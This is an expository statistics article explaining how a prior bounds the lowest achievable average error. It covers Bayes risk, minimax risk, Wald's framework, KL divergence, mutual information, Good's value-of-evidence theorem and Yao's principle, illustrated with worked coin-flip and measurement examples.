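# How a prior over the true parameter limits what any learner can know from finite data

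## What does it mean for a prior to limit what can be learned?

The Bayes risk of a problem is the smallest average error that any method of guessing can achieve when the unknown quantity varies at random according to a known probability distribution, called the prior. The prior, the kind of data and the measure of error together determine the Bayes risk, so more ingenuity or computing power cannot lower it. The concept comes from statistical decision theory and also appears in information theory and in philosophical work on induction, the problem of how anyone can generalize from a limited number of cases.

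Suppose a machine makes coins whose probability of heads, θ, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips one of these coins ten times and guesses θ. No guessing rule can have an expected squared error below 1/72 when averaged over such coins.

An expected squared error of 1/72 (about 0.0139) corresponds to a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. With no flips, the best guess is 1/2 and its expected squared error is 1/12, so ten flips reduce the error by a factor of six at most. This limit applies to the average error across the machine's coins, so a learner can beat it on a particular coin. For example, a person who answers 1/2 whatever the flips show will be exactly right about a fair coin, but badly wrong about many of the others.

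### The terms, defined on the coin

The parameter is the unknown θ, here the bias of a coin. The model is the family of data distributions, one for each value of θ. In ten flips, the coin produces X heads with probability proportional to θ^X (1 − θ)^(10 − X). The prior is the distribution of θ before anyone sees data, here uniform between 0 and 1, and the posterior is its distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior at each θ by the probability of the observed data at that θ, then rescaling so the total is 1.

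After seven heads in ten flips, for instance, the posterior is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. It peaks at 0.7, but its mean is 2/3, slightly closer to 1/2. *Some Further Notes on Bayesian Statistics* (2015), a handout from an MIT course, gives the general posterior after X heads in n flips as a Beta(X + 1, n − X + 1) distribution, which belongs to a standard family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its mean is (X + 1)/(n + 2). This use of the uniform prior goes back to Laplace in 1774 and perhaps to Bayes a decade earlier.

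An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess. Kandasamy's lecture slides, *Theoretical Foundations of Machine Learning*, define it as any function of the data, which includes rules that ignore the prior or most of the flips. The floor applies to all of these rules.

The loss is the penalty for a particular guess when the truth is θ. For the coin it is the squared difference, so a guess of 0.7 when θ is 0.6 has a loss of 0.01. Other problems use other losses, such as the absolute difference, or a penalty of 1 for choosing the wrong one of two hypotheses. The number 1/72 is specific to squared loss.

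Finally, the risk of an estimator is its expected loss at one fixed value of the parameter. If d is the estimator, X the data and L the loss, then

R(θ, d) = E[ L(θ, d(X)) ], with X drawn from the model at θ.

The risk is the average penalty in the long run if we keep θ fixed and repeatedly flip the coin ten times and guess θ. For the obvious estimator, the proportion of heads X/10, the risk is θ(1 − θ)/10.

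### Average risk and worst-case risk

Risk is a function of θ, and the functions for different estimators cross. Here are four rules for the ten-flip coin.

| Rule | Risk at θ = 0 | Risk at θ = 1/2 | Average over uniform θ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of heads, X/10 | 0 | 0.0250 | 0.0167 (1/60) | 0.0250 |
| Posterior mean, (X + 1)/12 | 0.0069 | 0.0174 | 0.0139 (1/72) | 0.0174 |
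| (X + √10/2)/(10 + √10) | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Always guess 1/2 | 0.2500 | 0 | 0.0833 (1/12) | 0.2500 |

The proportion of heads has no error when the coin cannot land heads. It does better than the posterior mean when θ is below about 0.14 or above about 0.86, and worse in between. No estimator does better at θ = 1/2 than the lazy rule in the last row, but that rule does very badly when θ is near 0 or 1. Someone could write an equally lazy rule for any other value of θ, so no single estimator can be best at every value. Comparing estimators therefore requires a way to summarize each estimator's error across all values of θ as one number.

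There are two standard ways. One is to average the risk over a prior π and look for the estimator with the smallest average. That smallest average is the Bayes risk:

r(π) = min over d of ∫ R(θ, d) π(θ) dθ

The other is to take each estimator's risk at its least convenient θ and look for the estimator whose worst case is mildest. This gives the minimax risk:

M = min over d of [ max over θ of R(θ, d) ]

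*On Bayes risk lower bounds* (Chen, Guntuboyina and Zhang, 2014) uses infimum and supremum instead of min and max in both, which covers cases where estimators approach the best value without reaching it. For the ten-flip coin, the Bayes risk under the uniform prior is 1/72. The estimator in the second row of the table attains this risk, and proving that no estimator can do better takes a short argument about the posterior. The minimax risk is 0.0144, and the rule in the third row attains it.

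Worst-case risk and average risk can rank the same two estimators in opposite orders. *Decision Theory Basics* (Nobel, 2025) compares the proportion of heads with the third rule. The third rule has lower worst-case risk for any number of flips, but the proportion of heads has lower average risk under the uniform prior from twenty flips on. The choice of summary depends on whether one is more concerned about the worst case or the average. Chen and colleagues call the worst-case assumption "sometimes over-pessimistic" because the parameter value that gives the highest risk may hardly ever occur.

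"Bayes risk" has two meanings that are easily confused. Nobel, like Bloem-Reddy, uses it in *Statistical Decision Theory* for the average risk of any estimator, so the proportion of heads has a Bayes risk of 1/60. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for the minimum over all estimators, and only this minimum is a lower bound on every estimator's average risk.

### Wald's framework

Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, put the two summaries into a single theory that generalized an older idea. *Decision functions*, a textbook chapter, quotes Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1887 that Gauss and Laplace had taught measurers to report the value that can "most advantageously be assigned", given how often errors occur and how serious they are. According to *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), a first outline of the theory, with loss and risk functions, appeared in 1939,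 and the connection with game theory in 1945.

In the game, Nature picks the true distribution and the experimenter picks a procedure, neither sees the other's choice, and the experimenter bears the risk. Wald's version of risk also included the cost of collecting the data. A prior is what game theorists call a mixed strategy for Nature, meaning that Nature chooses the distribution by lottery. A Bayes procedure is the experimenter's best reply to one particular lottery, and a minimax procedure is the safest choice for an experimenter who does not know which lottery Nature is using. Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it not unreasonable to act as though it did.

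The framework applies to any decision, even one made without data. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of university course notes, gives the example of a commuter choosing how to get to work. Driving has a loss of 3 in rain and 5 in sun, the bus 5 and 2, and cycling 8 and 0. If the chance of sun is 90 percent, cycling is best and the Bayes risk is 0.8. At even odds, the bus is best and the Bayes risk is 3.5. A commuter who has no idea of the odds can drive with probability 3/5 and otherwise take the bus. The expected loss is then 3.8 in either weather, and no other plan has a lower worst-case expected loss. This minimax risk doesn't depend on the prior, unlike the Bayes risk.

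A theorem of Wald's explains why priors appear even in the work of statisticians who reject them. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) proves that, under weak conditions, for any procedure there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no larger at any value of the parameter. Anyone who cares only about risk can therefore restrict the search to Bayes procedures.

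Wald warned in his 1950 book that in many problems nobody can assume a prior exists, and that where one does exist, the experimenter usually does not know it. He included Bayes procedures mainly because his theorems needed them.

### Three things a prior can be

The uniform distribution in the coin example came from an imaginary machine. In practice, "the prior" may mean a learner's beliefs, the real frequencies in a population of problems, or a device in a proof. The formulas above hold in all three cases, but 1/72 means something different in each.

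A prior can express a person's beliefs. Someone who has a single coin and no machine in mind may still spread their confidence evenly over the values of θ. Given those beliefs, the smallest squared error they can expect from any rule using ten flips is 1/72. A second person, who suspects that the coin is roughly fair and expresses this as a Beta(5, 5) prior, has a floor of 1/88 for the same coin and the same flips. Both calculations are correct, but whether either number limits the actual error depends on where the coin came from.

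In *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making* (1962), Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of the theory of hypothesis testing, complained that writers who treat probability as a measure of confidence merely "authorize" the use of made-up priors and never say what verifiable consequences follow. The complaint has some force when an error floor rests only on one person's beliefs, but less when nobody claims to believe the prior. *What is a prior distribution?* (2012), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a bathroom scale with a typical error of 0.1 kg and a prior for a person's weight centered on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. Nobody would believe that prior, because it makes a negative weight as likely as a positive one. It still works, because the error floor it implies is practically identical to the scale's own error variance. The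 post recommends thinking of a prior as one more assumption in a model.

Neyman accepted priors that come from a chance mechanism, and gave an example from genetics. A hybrid plant, with one dominant and one recessive copy of a gene, fertilizes itself. By Mendel's laws, an offspring that shows the dominant trait has two dominant copies (is pure) with probability 1/3 and one of each (is mixed) with probability 2/3. To find out which, a breeder lets the offspring fertilize itself and counts recessives among ten descendants. A single recessive shows that the plant is mixed. If all ten show the dominant trait, the breeder's best policy is to declare the plant pure. But a mixed plant produces ten such descendants with probability (3/4)¹⁰, about 5.6 percent, so the policy is wrong for about 3.8 percent of plants (2/3 of 5.6). Because the prior probabilities are actual frequencies among the plants,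 no breeder working with ten descendants will have a lower error rate over many repetitions, whatever the breeder believes.

Such clean cases are rare, as Neyman admitted. More often there is a real population whose frequencies are unknown, and past cases can stand in for the missing prior. Neyman illustrates this with two clinics and a method that Herbert Robbins published in 1955. A patient in each clinic scores 5 on a test whose result is a random count with unknown mean θ. Clinic A has records of 100 earlier scores of 5 and 200 of 6, while clinic B has 1,000 and 500. Robbins's formula for this kind of count multiplies 6 by the ratio of sixes to fives, which gives an estimate of θ of 12 for the patient in clinic A and 3 for the patient in clinic B. The estimates differ fourfold, even though the test results are identical, because the patients come from different populations.

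Neyman objected to using a prior when no population exists. For example, the number of defective shoes in a San Francisco lot has nothing to do with the number in a New York lot, and he thought it extremely far-fetched to treat both as draws from one distribution.

Yet even there, a statistician may use a prior as a device for showing that every procedure must do badly somewhere. Kandasamy's recipe is to choose any prior over the possible parameter values, compute or bound its Bayes risk, and use the result as a lower bound on the minimax risk. Nobody has to believe the prior or find a population that matches it. The third rule in the table comes from such a prior, Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which narrows around 1/2 as the number of flips n grows: its standard deviation is 0.25 for ten flips and 0.09 for a thousand. "Why would our prior belief/knowledge about p depend on n?" asks Bloem-Reddy, writing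 p for the coin's bias. A prior that expressed our beliefs about the coin would not depend on n. The lower bound obtained this way applies to the worst case and doesn't measure how hard it is to estimate the bias of a typical coin.

### Two measures of information

Computing a Bayes risk exactly is often impractical, and many of the substitutes rely on two quantities from information theory.

The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q. It is the expected log ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under P:

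D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ], summed over the outcomes x.

The divergence is in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose P is a coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time and Q is a fair coin. Then D(P‖Q) = (3/4) log₂(3/2) + (1/4) log₂(1/2), or about 0.19 bits. This is the average evidence that one flip of the biased coin provides against the hypothesis that it is fair. The order matters, since the divergence is 0.21 bits with the fair coin first. If P can produce an outcome to which Q gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite, because a single such outcome refutes Q.

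Mutual information measures how much the data are expected to reduce uncertainty about the parameter. Write P_θ for the distribution of the data at θ, and P̄ for the distribution of the data after averaging over the prior. Then

I(θ; X) = the average over the prior of D(P_θ‖P̄).

Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one that lands heads 3/4 of the time and one that lands heads 1/4 of the time, and someone picks one at random and flips it once. Averaged over the two coins, heads and tails are equally likely, so P̄ is a fair coin. Each coin's divergence from P̄ is 0.19 bits, so the mutual information is also 0.19 bits. Tracking the uncertainty directly gives the same figure. Before the flip, the two coins are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. After the flip, whichever way it lands, the odds are 3 to 1, which leaves 0.81 bits, so the flip removes 0.19 bits. Someone who then guesses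 the more likely coin will still be wrong a quarter of the time.

Chen and colleagues point out that mutual information depends only on the prior and the model, not on the estimator or the loss. A single calculation of it can therefore bound the error of every estimator.

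## Why can no procedure beat the posterior's average error?

The proof that no rule can have an average error below 1/72 on the ten-flip coin groups coins by their flips instead of their bias. Suppose the machine makes 1.1 million coins, and someone flips each one ten times and sorts them into eleven piles by number of heads. Under the uniform prior all eleven counts are equally likely, so each pile gets about 100,000 coins. The biases in the seven-heads pile follow the posterior after seven heads. Someone who knows only the number of heads cannot tell these coins apart, so they have to make the same guess for all of them. The best anyone can do is choose the guess with the smallest average loss in each pile.

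### Averaging in the other order

In symbols, let p(x|θ) be the probability of data x at θ, and p(x) the probability of x after averaging over the prior. The average risk of an estimator d is

∫ π(θ) [ Σ p(x|θ) L(θ, d(x)) ] dθ, with the sum over all possible datasets x.

The bracket is the risk at one value of θ. By Bayes' rule, π(θ)p(x|θ) equals p(x)π(θ|x), where π(θ|x) is the posterior, because both are the joint probability of θ and x. Substituting this and averaging over θ first gives

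Σ p(x) [ ∫ L(θ, d(x)) π(θ|x) dθ ].

The new bracket is the posterior expected loss, the average loss in one pile. It depends on d only through the guess for that one dataset, so we can minimize each bracket separately. Let d* be the rule that picks the guess with the least posterior expected loss for every x. Any other rule has a posterior expected loss at least as large on every dataset, so its average is at least as large too. Hoff (2013) gives this proof in *Bayes estimators* and notes that we may change the order of averaging because the loss is never negative.

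The argument covers every estimator. Another estimator can beat d* at particular values of θ, but it has to lose at least as much elsewhere.

Hoff also proves a converse. If a rule attains the floor and the floor is finite, its guess minimizes posterior expected loss on every dataset, except perhaps on datasets that have probability zero under the prior. Suppose half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Ten flips then give ten heads or none, and a rule that guesses 1 after ten heads and 0 after none makes no errors, whatever it would have guessed after three heads. All such rules are optimal for this prior, though some would do very badly on an ordinary coin.

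Together, the two results show that two attitudes to Bayesian methods, which Hoff labels subjective and pragmatic, lead to the same rule. A subjective Bayesian picks the guess with the least expected loss for the dataset in hand, given current beliefs. A pragmatic Bayesian treats the prior as weights and wants a rule whose risk is low at the values of θ that matter most.

Randomizing does not help either of them. Suppose that after seven heads someone tosses a second, fair coin to choose between guessing 0.6 and guessing 0.7. Their posterior expected loss is halfway between the losses of the two guesses (0.0215 and 0.0182), so they would do better to guess 0.7 every time. The expected loss of a randomized guess is a weighted average of the losses of fixed guesses, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. Randomizing can lower the worst-case loss, as it did for the commuter who didn't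 know the odds of rain, but it can't beat the best fixed guess on average over a known prior.

### The posterior mean and the posterior variance

The best guess depends on the loss. It is the posterior mean under squared loss and the posterior median under absolute loss. After seven heads in ten flips, the median is 0.676, slightly above the mean. If θ can take only a few values and every wrong answer has the same loss, the best guess is the most probable value.

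For squared loss, let m(x) be the posterior mean and g any guess. Then

E[ (θ − g)² | x ] = Var(θ|x) + (g − m(x))².

Salzer and Wang (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Point Estimation*, prove this by writing θ − g as (θ − m(x)) + (m(x) − g) and expanding the square. The cross term disappears because θ − m(x) averages to zero under the posterior. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the guess, and the second is zero only when g is the posterior mean. Averaging over datasets gives the average risk of any rule d:

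average risk of d = E[ Var(θ|X) ] + E[ (d(X) − m(X))² ].

The lowest average squared error any rule can achieve is therefore the expected posterior variance. A rule's average error exceeds this minimum by the mean squared distance between its estimate and the posterior mean. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) derives the same division into a minimum and an excess for any loss. The excess is zero when the rule always picks the guess with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

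The formula reproduces the averages for the ten-flip coin. The proportion of heads, X/10, differs from the posterior mean, (X + 1)/12, by (X − 5)/60. The mean of (X − 5)² over the eleven equally likely counts is 10, so the excess is 10/3600, or 1/360. Adding that to the minimum average squared error, 1/72, gives 1/60 for the proportion of heads. Someone who draws a guess at random from the posterior has an average squared error of 1/36, twice the minimum, because the guess and the truth vary independently around the same mean, given the flips.

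The optimal rule is biased, meaning that its guesses do not average out to the true value. For coins with θ = 0.9, the posterior mean after ten flips averages 0.83. Hoff proves that under squared loss, an unbiased rule always has an average error above the floor, unless the floor is zero. The proportion of heads, for example, is unbiased, and its average error is 20 percent above the floor.

Applying the formula to someone who ignores the data and always guesses the prior mean gives the law of total variance. The average error of that guess is the variance of the prior, so

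Var(θ) = E[ Var(θ|X) ] + Var( m(X) ).

The data remove part of the prior variance, equal to the variance of the posterior mean, and the average variance that remains is the floor. For the ten-flip coin, the posterior mean is equally likely to be 1/12, 2/12, and so on up to 11/12, so its variance is 5/72. The prior variance is 1/12, or 6/72, which leaves a floor of 1/72. If the posterior mean would barely move whatever the data turned out to be, the data can remove very little of the error.

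### The coin with any Beta prior

The same split gives the lowest possible average error for a coin with any Beta(a, b) prior. After X heads in n flips, the posterior is Beta(a + X, b + n − X), so the prior has the same effect as having already seen heads a times and tails b times. The posterior variance depends on X, and Salzer and Wang say that averaging it over X directly is difficult. They instead calculate the risk of the posterior mean at each θ and average that risk over the prior.

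A shorter derivation follows one flip at a time. Suppose the current distribution of θ is Beta(α, β), with t = α + β and mean μ = α/t. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/(t + 1). The next flip moves the mean to (α + 1)/(t + 1) if it lands heads, which has probability μ, and to α/(t + 1) if it lands tails. These two values are 1/(t + 1) apart, so the variance of the new mean is μ(1 − μ)/(t + 1)². By the law of total variance, the flip removes this amount on average, which is 1/(t + 1) of the current variance, so t/(t + 1) of it remains. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on predicting success rates from a few trials, states this factor.

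Over n flips, t rises from a + b to a + b + n, and the product of the factors is (a + b)/(a + b + n). The variance of the prior is ab/((a + b)²(a + b + 1)), so the floor is

ab / [ (a + b)(a + b + 1)(a + b + n) ].

The lowest possible average squared error falls to half the prior variance when the number of flips, n, equals a + b. With the uniform prior, a = b = 1, it is 1/(6(n + 2)). Using the proportion of heads as the estimate gives an average squared error of 1/(6n) under the same prior.

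| Flips n | Floor, uniform prior | Typical miss at that floor | Average error of X/n, uniform prior | Floor, Beta(5, 5) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.29 | undefined | 0.0227 |
| 10 | 0.0139 | 0.12 | 0.0167 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.00163 | 0.040 | 0.00167 | 0.00207 |

After a hundred flips, the average error of the proportion of heads is only 2 percent above the floor. A better estimator could barely reduce it, so reducing it much further requires more flips.

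The last column shows that a narrower prior does not guarantee a lower floor. Beta(5, 5) describes a machine whose coins are mostly close to fair. Knowing this helps at first, but beyond twenty flips the floor for these coins is higher than the floor for coins of every bias. Flips of a nearly fair coin vary more than flips of a very biased one, and with many flips this noise matters more than the information from the prior.

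### Gaussian measurements

Now suppose θ is a quantity such as a person's weight. Its prior is a normal (Gaussian) distribution with variance τ², and each of n independent measurements adds normal error with variance σ². Multiplying the normal curves together gives a normal posterior with variance

1 / ( n/σ² + 1/τ² ).

The posterior variance does not depend on the measured values, so it is the same for every dataset of a given size. Averaging it over datasets therefore leaves it unchanged, and no procedure can have a lower average error. The formula is easier to read in terms of precision, the reciprocal of variance. The posterior precision is the sum of 1/τ² from the prior and 1/σ² from each measurement.

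Suppose weights in a population have a standard deviation of τ = 10 kg, and a crude scale has a typical error of σ = 5 kg. After one weighing, the lowest mean squared error any procedure can average over the population is 1/(1/25 + 1/100) = 20, or a typical error of about 4.5 kg. Using the reading alone gives a mean squared error of 25. After four weighings, the minimum is 5.9, while the average of the four readings has a mean squared error of 6.25. The prior provides as much information as σ²/τ² measurements, which here is a quarter of a weighing. In the bathroom-scale example on Gelman's blog, the absurdly wide prior provides as much as one ten-billionth of a weighing.

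The estimator with the lowest possible average risk, 20, moves the reading one fifth of the way toward the population average. For a person who is δ kg from that average, its risk is 16 + 0.04δ². This is lower than the raw reading's risk of 25 for anyone within 15 kg of the average, about 87 percent of the population, and higher for everyone farther away. For a person 30 kg above the average, it is 52.

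### More data cannot raise the floor

Both formulas fall as n grows. More data can never raise the floor, whatever the model, prior or loss. This follows from a lemma that Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, call a data-processing inequality. Let V be the data, and let U be a report made from V, possibly with added noise, but with no further access to θ. By the lemma, the floor for guessing θ from U is at least as high as the floor for guessing it from V.

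The proof starts with the best rule for guessing from U. Someone who has V can imitate the report U by drawing a substitute, U′, from the distribution of U given V. The pair (θ, U′) then has the same joint distribution as (θ, U), so the rule has the same average loss on U′ as on U. Drawing U′ and applying the rule to it is a randomized rule for guessing from V. Randomizing cannot get below the floor for V, so the floor for V is no higher than the floor for U.

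Suppose a clerk watches one flip of a coin from the uniform machine and writes down the wrong result a quarter of the time. A correct record of the flip would lower the floor from 1/12 (0.083) to 1/18 (0.056), but the clerk's record lowers it only to 11/144 (0.076). Anyone who saw the flip could make an equally unreliable record by tossing two fair coins and reversing the result when both land heads.

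It follows that an extra observation cannot raise the floor, because a person with n + 1 observations can ignore one. The lemma also shows that the number of heads has the same floor as the full sequence, so the order can be ignored. Given the number of heads, every order is equally likely whatever the bias, so someone who has only the count can generate a random sequence that is statistically as good as the real one.

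This guarantee applies to the best rule for each amount of data, but a fixed rule can do worse with more data. Suppose someone guesses 1/2 before any flips and the proportion of heads afterwards. Under the uniform prior, the average error is 1/12 with no flips and 1/6 after one, because the guess jumps to 0 or 1. A second flip brings the error back to 1/12. Iqbal and Rainforth study experimenters who give their data to someone with a fixed procedure, such as a regulator who applies a prespecified test to a clinical trial. They prove that better data can then increase the expected loss, so an experimenter who knows the procedure may reasonably prefer a less informative experiment.

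David Blackwell proved a converse to the lemma in the early 1950s. If one experiment's floor is no higher than a second's for every prior and every loss, then someone with the first experiment's data can simulate the second's by adding noise. Iqbal and Rainforth state the result for finitely many parameter values and bounded losses. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this ranks experiments only partially. For many pairs, which experiment has the lower floor depends on the prior and the loss.

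Which of two tests is more informative can depend on the prior. Suppose test A for faulty machines never gives a false alarm but misses half the faults, while test B catches every fault but gives a false alarm on half the working machines. If 20 percent of machines are faulty, the lowest possible error rate is 10 percent with A and 20 percent with B. If 80 percent are faulty, it is 20 percent with A and 10 percent with B.

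### The value of knowledge

Philosophers reached the same result while asking why anyone should prefer a probability that takes more evidence into account. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the question to C. D. Broad in 1914 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Hosiasson, a Polish logician, illustrated it in 1931 with a face-down playing card. The probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. But if the card has a mark on its back, and only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, the probability given that evidence is 1/5. A. J. Ayer later objected that if probability is a logical relation between evidence and hypothesis, both figures are correct, and the theory gives no reason to act on the second.

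I. J. Good's answer, published in 1967, considers someone who must choose an act and can first make a free observation. For each act j and each possible result k of the observation, let f(j, k) be the expected loss from choosing j when k occurs, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

If we choose j separately for each k to minimize f(j, k), the sum of the resulting values is at most the smallest sum we can get by using the same j for every k:  Σ over k of [ min over j of f(j, k) ] ≤ min over j of [ Σ over k of f(j, k) ].

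The left side is the expected loss of someone who sees the observation and then chooses the best act for it. The right side is the expected loss of someone who chooses one act without seeing the observation. The inequality holds because the person who sees the observation could still choose that one act every time. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the observation shows.

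A forecast may or may not help the commuter choose between cycling and driving. If rain and sun are equally likely, a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time lowers the smallest expected loss from 3.5 to 2.5, because the commuter can cycle when the forecast is for sun and drive when it is for rain. But if the chance of sun is already 90 percent and the forecast is right only 60 percent of the time, the commuter should cycle whatever the forecast, so having it does not lower the expected loss.

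According to Good's theorem, we should collect free evidence, but Ayer had asked why we should use the evidence we already have. Good replied that consulting our own records is an observation, and practically a free one. Xu and Raginsky derive the theorem as a special case of their lemma, because anyone who has two pieces of evidence can discard one.

Others had found the result before Good. *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a two-page note that remained unpublished for some sixty years after Ramsey's death in 1930, proves a version of it. In the proof, the benefit a person expects from acting on a probability p curves upward as a function of p, so learning something that spreads p out raises the average benefit. Leonard Savage published an independent proof in 1954.

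Hosiasson's paper gives two arguments with different assumptions about the probabilities. In the first, she assumes that the probabilities guiding a series of bets equal the real frequencies of the events, and concludes that a better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much as a less-informed one. In the second, she assumes only that the probabilities are the bettor's degrees of belief, and concludes that the better-informed bettor's expected gains are at least as large.

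### When an observation increases uncertainty

A single observation can still leave someone less certain than before. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 9), under which a coin lands heads one time in ten on average. Its variance is 0.0082. If the first flip lands heads, the posterior is Beta(2, 9) and the variance rises to 0.0124. If it lands tails, the variance falls to 0.0069. Tails has probability 0.9, so the expected variance after the flip is 0.0074, which is 10/11 of the original, as the formula requires.

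The variance rises after heads because the mean moves from 0.10 to 0.18. For a given value of a + b, a Beta distribution has the largest variance when its mean is 1/2. Heads moves the mean toward 1/2, which raises the variance more than the extra flip lowers it. Cook (2026), in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?*, uses the same kind of model to show that surprising data can increase uncertainty. This cannot happen in the Gaussian model, where every measurement adds the same precision.

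With a uniform prior, no set of flips can raise the posterior variance above its initial 1/12. *BDA3 Chapter 2 Exercise 5*, a worked textbook solution, proves that the variance after n flips is at most 1/(4(n + 3)). The variance can still rise as more flips are observed. It is 0.0267 after three heads and 0.0278 if three tails follow, despite twice as much data.

A study planned around the floor, which is an average over datasets, can miss its target on the particular dataset it collects. A common planning method is to choose the smallest sample for which the expected posterior variance is below a target. Martin and Elster (2019), in *The variation of the posterior variance and Bayesian sample size determination*, tested this method on 5,784 international football matches, aiming to estimate the average number of goals per match to within 0.3. For each of many priors, they drew 1,000 random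 samples of the recommended size. Except with very narrow priors, more than 60 percent of the samples met the target only when the prior mean was higher than the true average of 2.71 goals.

To fix this, they require the expected posterior variance plus twice its standard deviation to be below the target. In a second test, on the lengths of pop songs, this stricter rule raised the recommended sample for one prior from 24 songs to 49. With the football data, it met the target in more than 95 percent of samples for many of the priors.

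## How does an average over a prior bound the worst case?

The Bayes risk limits average performance, but it also limits performance at the worst value of the parameter, even for people who reject the prior. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so for any estimator d and any prior π,

r(π) ≤ ∫ R(θ, d) π(θ) dθ ≤ max over θ of R(θ, d).

This holds for every d, including the one with the smallest worst-case risk, so the Bayes risk r(π) of any prior π is at most the minimax risk M.

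For the ten-flip coin, the uniform prior gives a lower bound of 1/72, or 0.0139, on the risk that every rule must have at some θ. The Beta(5, 5) prior gives a weaker bound of 1/88, or 0.0114. A prior that puts all its weight on one value gives a bound of zero, because always guessing that value produces no error under that prior. The uniform prior's bound is close to the minimax risk, which is 0.0144.

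### The opponent who picks the prior

Suppose one side in Wald's game must move first. If Nature announces a prior π, the statistician replies with the Bayes rule, with expected loss r(π), so Nature's best choice is the prior with the largest Bayes risk. If the statistician announces an estimator first, Nature puts all the weight on the θ where that estimator does worst, and the statistician can do no better than M. The statistician never does worse by moving second, so the largest Bayes risk is at most M. The lecture notes *Bayes and minimax risk* give this as a second proof of the inequality.

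A prior is least favorable if no other prior has a larger Bayes risk. Searching for one is easier because the Bayes risk is a concave function of the prior, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. To see why it is concave, suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two priors the parameter is drawn from. A statistician who sees the toss can achieve an expected loss equal to the average of the two Bayes risks, and one who doesn't see it can do no better. The Bayes risk of the mixture is therefore at least that average.

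Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, gives a test for whether a search has succeeded. Let d* be the Bayes rule for π. Its worst case is at least M, so

r(π) ≤ M ≤ max over θ of R(θ, d*).

If the two ends are equal, d* is minimax and π is least favorable. This requires π to put all its weight on values of θ where the risk of d* is highest. A Bayes rule with the same risk at every θ always meets this condition. If the ends differ, the minimax risk still lies between them.

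### When the best lower bound is exact

The largest Bayes risk can be smaller than the minimax risk, for example when the statistician is not allowed to randomize. Suppose someone has to guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1, without any data, and loses 1 if the guess is wrong. Any fixed guess has a worst-case loss of 1, but the Bayes risk is at most 1/2 under any prior. Guessing by tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of 1/2 for either digit, which makes the minimax risk equal to the largest Bayes risk. Randomizing is unnecessary under squared loss, because replacing a random guess with its average never increases the expected loss.

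The two quantities are equal when θ has finitely many possible values and either the statistician can randomize or the loss is squared error. *Bayes and minimax risk* treats this case as a pair of optimization problems, in which the prior probabilities are the Lagrange multipliers for the limits on risk at each θ. Equality also holds when θ lies in a closed, bounded interval and the risk of every rule varies continuously with θ, as it does for the coin.

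The bound can be useless when θ is unbounded. The same notes give the example of guessing an unknown whole number θ without any data, where the loss is 1 if the guess is too low and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows the prior can guess a number so large that θ almost certainly doesn't exceed it, so every prior has a Bayes risk of 0. But whatever rule the statistician chooses, a large enough θ will almost certainly exceed the guess, so the minimax risk is 1.

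### Yao's principle

Computer scientists use the same inequality to prove that problems are hard for randomized algorithms. In their version, the unknown parameter is the input, the estimator is the algorithm, and the loss is a quantity such as running time. A randomized algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. Yao's principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977, is that a randomized algorithm's expected loss on its worst input is at least the average loss of the best deterministic algorithm over any distribution of inputs. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) presents the principle as a two-player game, as Wald did for statistics.

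Suppose a prize is in one of 100 boxes and an algorithm opens boxes until it finds the prize. If the prize is equally likely to be in any box, every search order that never repeats a box takes 50.5 openings on average. Every randomized search therefore takes at least 50.5 openings on average for some location of the prize. Opening the boxes in random order without repeats takes exactly 50.5 on average for every location, so 50.5 is the best possible worst-case average.

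*Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future* (2015) points out that changing the order of summation is enough to prove the lower bound, without any theorem from game theory. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Transpose-free linear algebra* (2026) constructs hard distributions of matrices to bound how many queries an algorithm needs if it can't use a matrix's transpose.

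### The minimax rule for a coin

Hoff finds the minimax rule for a coin by looking for a Bayes rule with constant risk. Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the posterior mean after n flips is (a + X)/(a + b + n), and its risk is

[ nθ(1 − θ) + (a − (a + b)θ)² ] / (a + b + n)².

The first term in the numerator comes from the variance of the guess and the second from its bias. When we multiply out the numerator, the coefficient of θ² is (a + b)² − n and the coefficient of θ is n − 2a(a + b). Both are zero when a = b = √n/2. The risk is then

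1 / ( 4(1 + √n)² )

at every θ, so the rule is minimax and the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is least favorable. This prior has to narrow as n grows, because only at that width do the variance and the squared bias add up to the same total for every coin.

| Flips n | Minimax risk | Worst case of X/n | Coins on which the minimax rule beats X/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0144 | 0.0250 | θ from 0.17 to 0.83 |
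| 100 | 0.00207 | 0.00250 | θ from 0.29 to 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.0000245 | 0.0000250 | θ from 0.43 to 0.57 |

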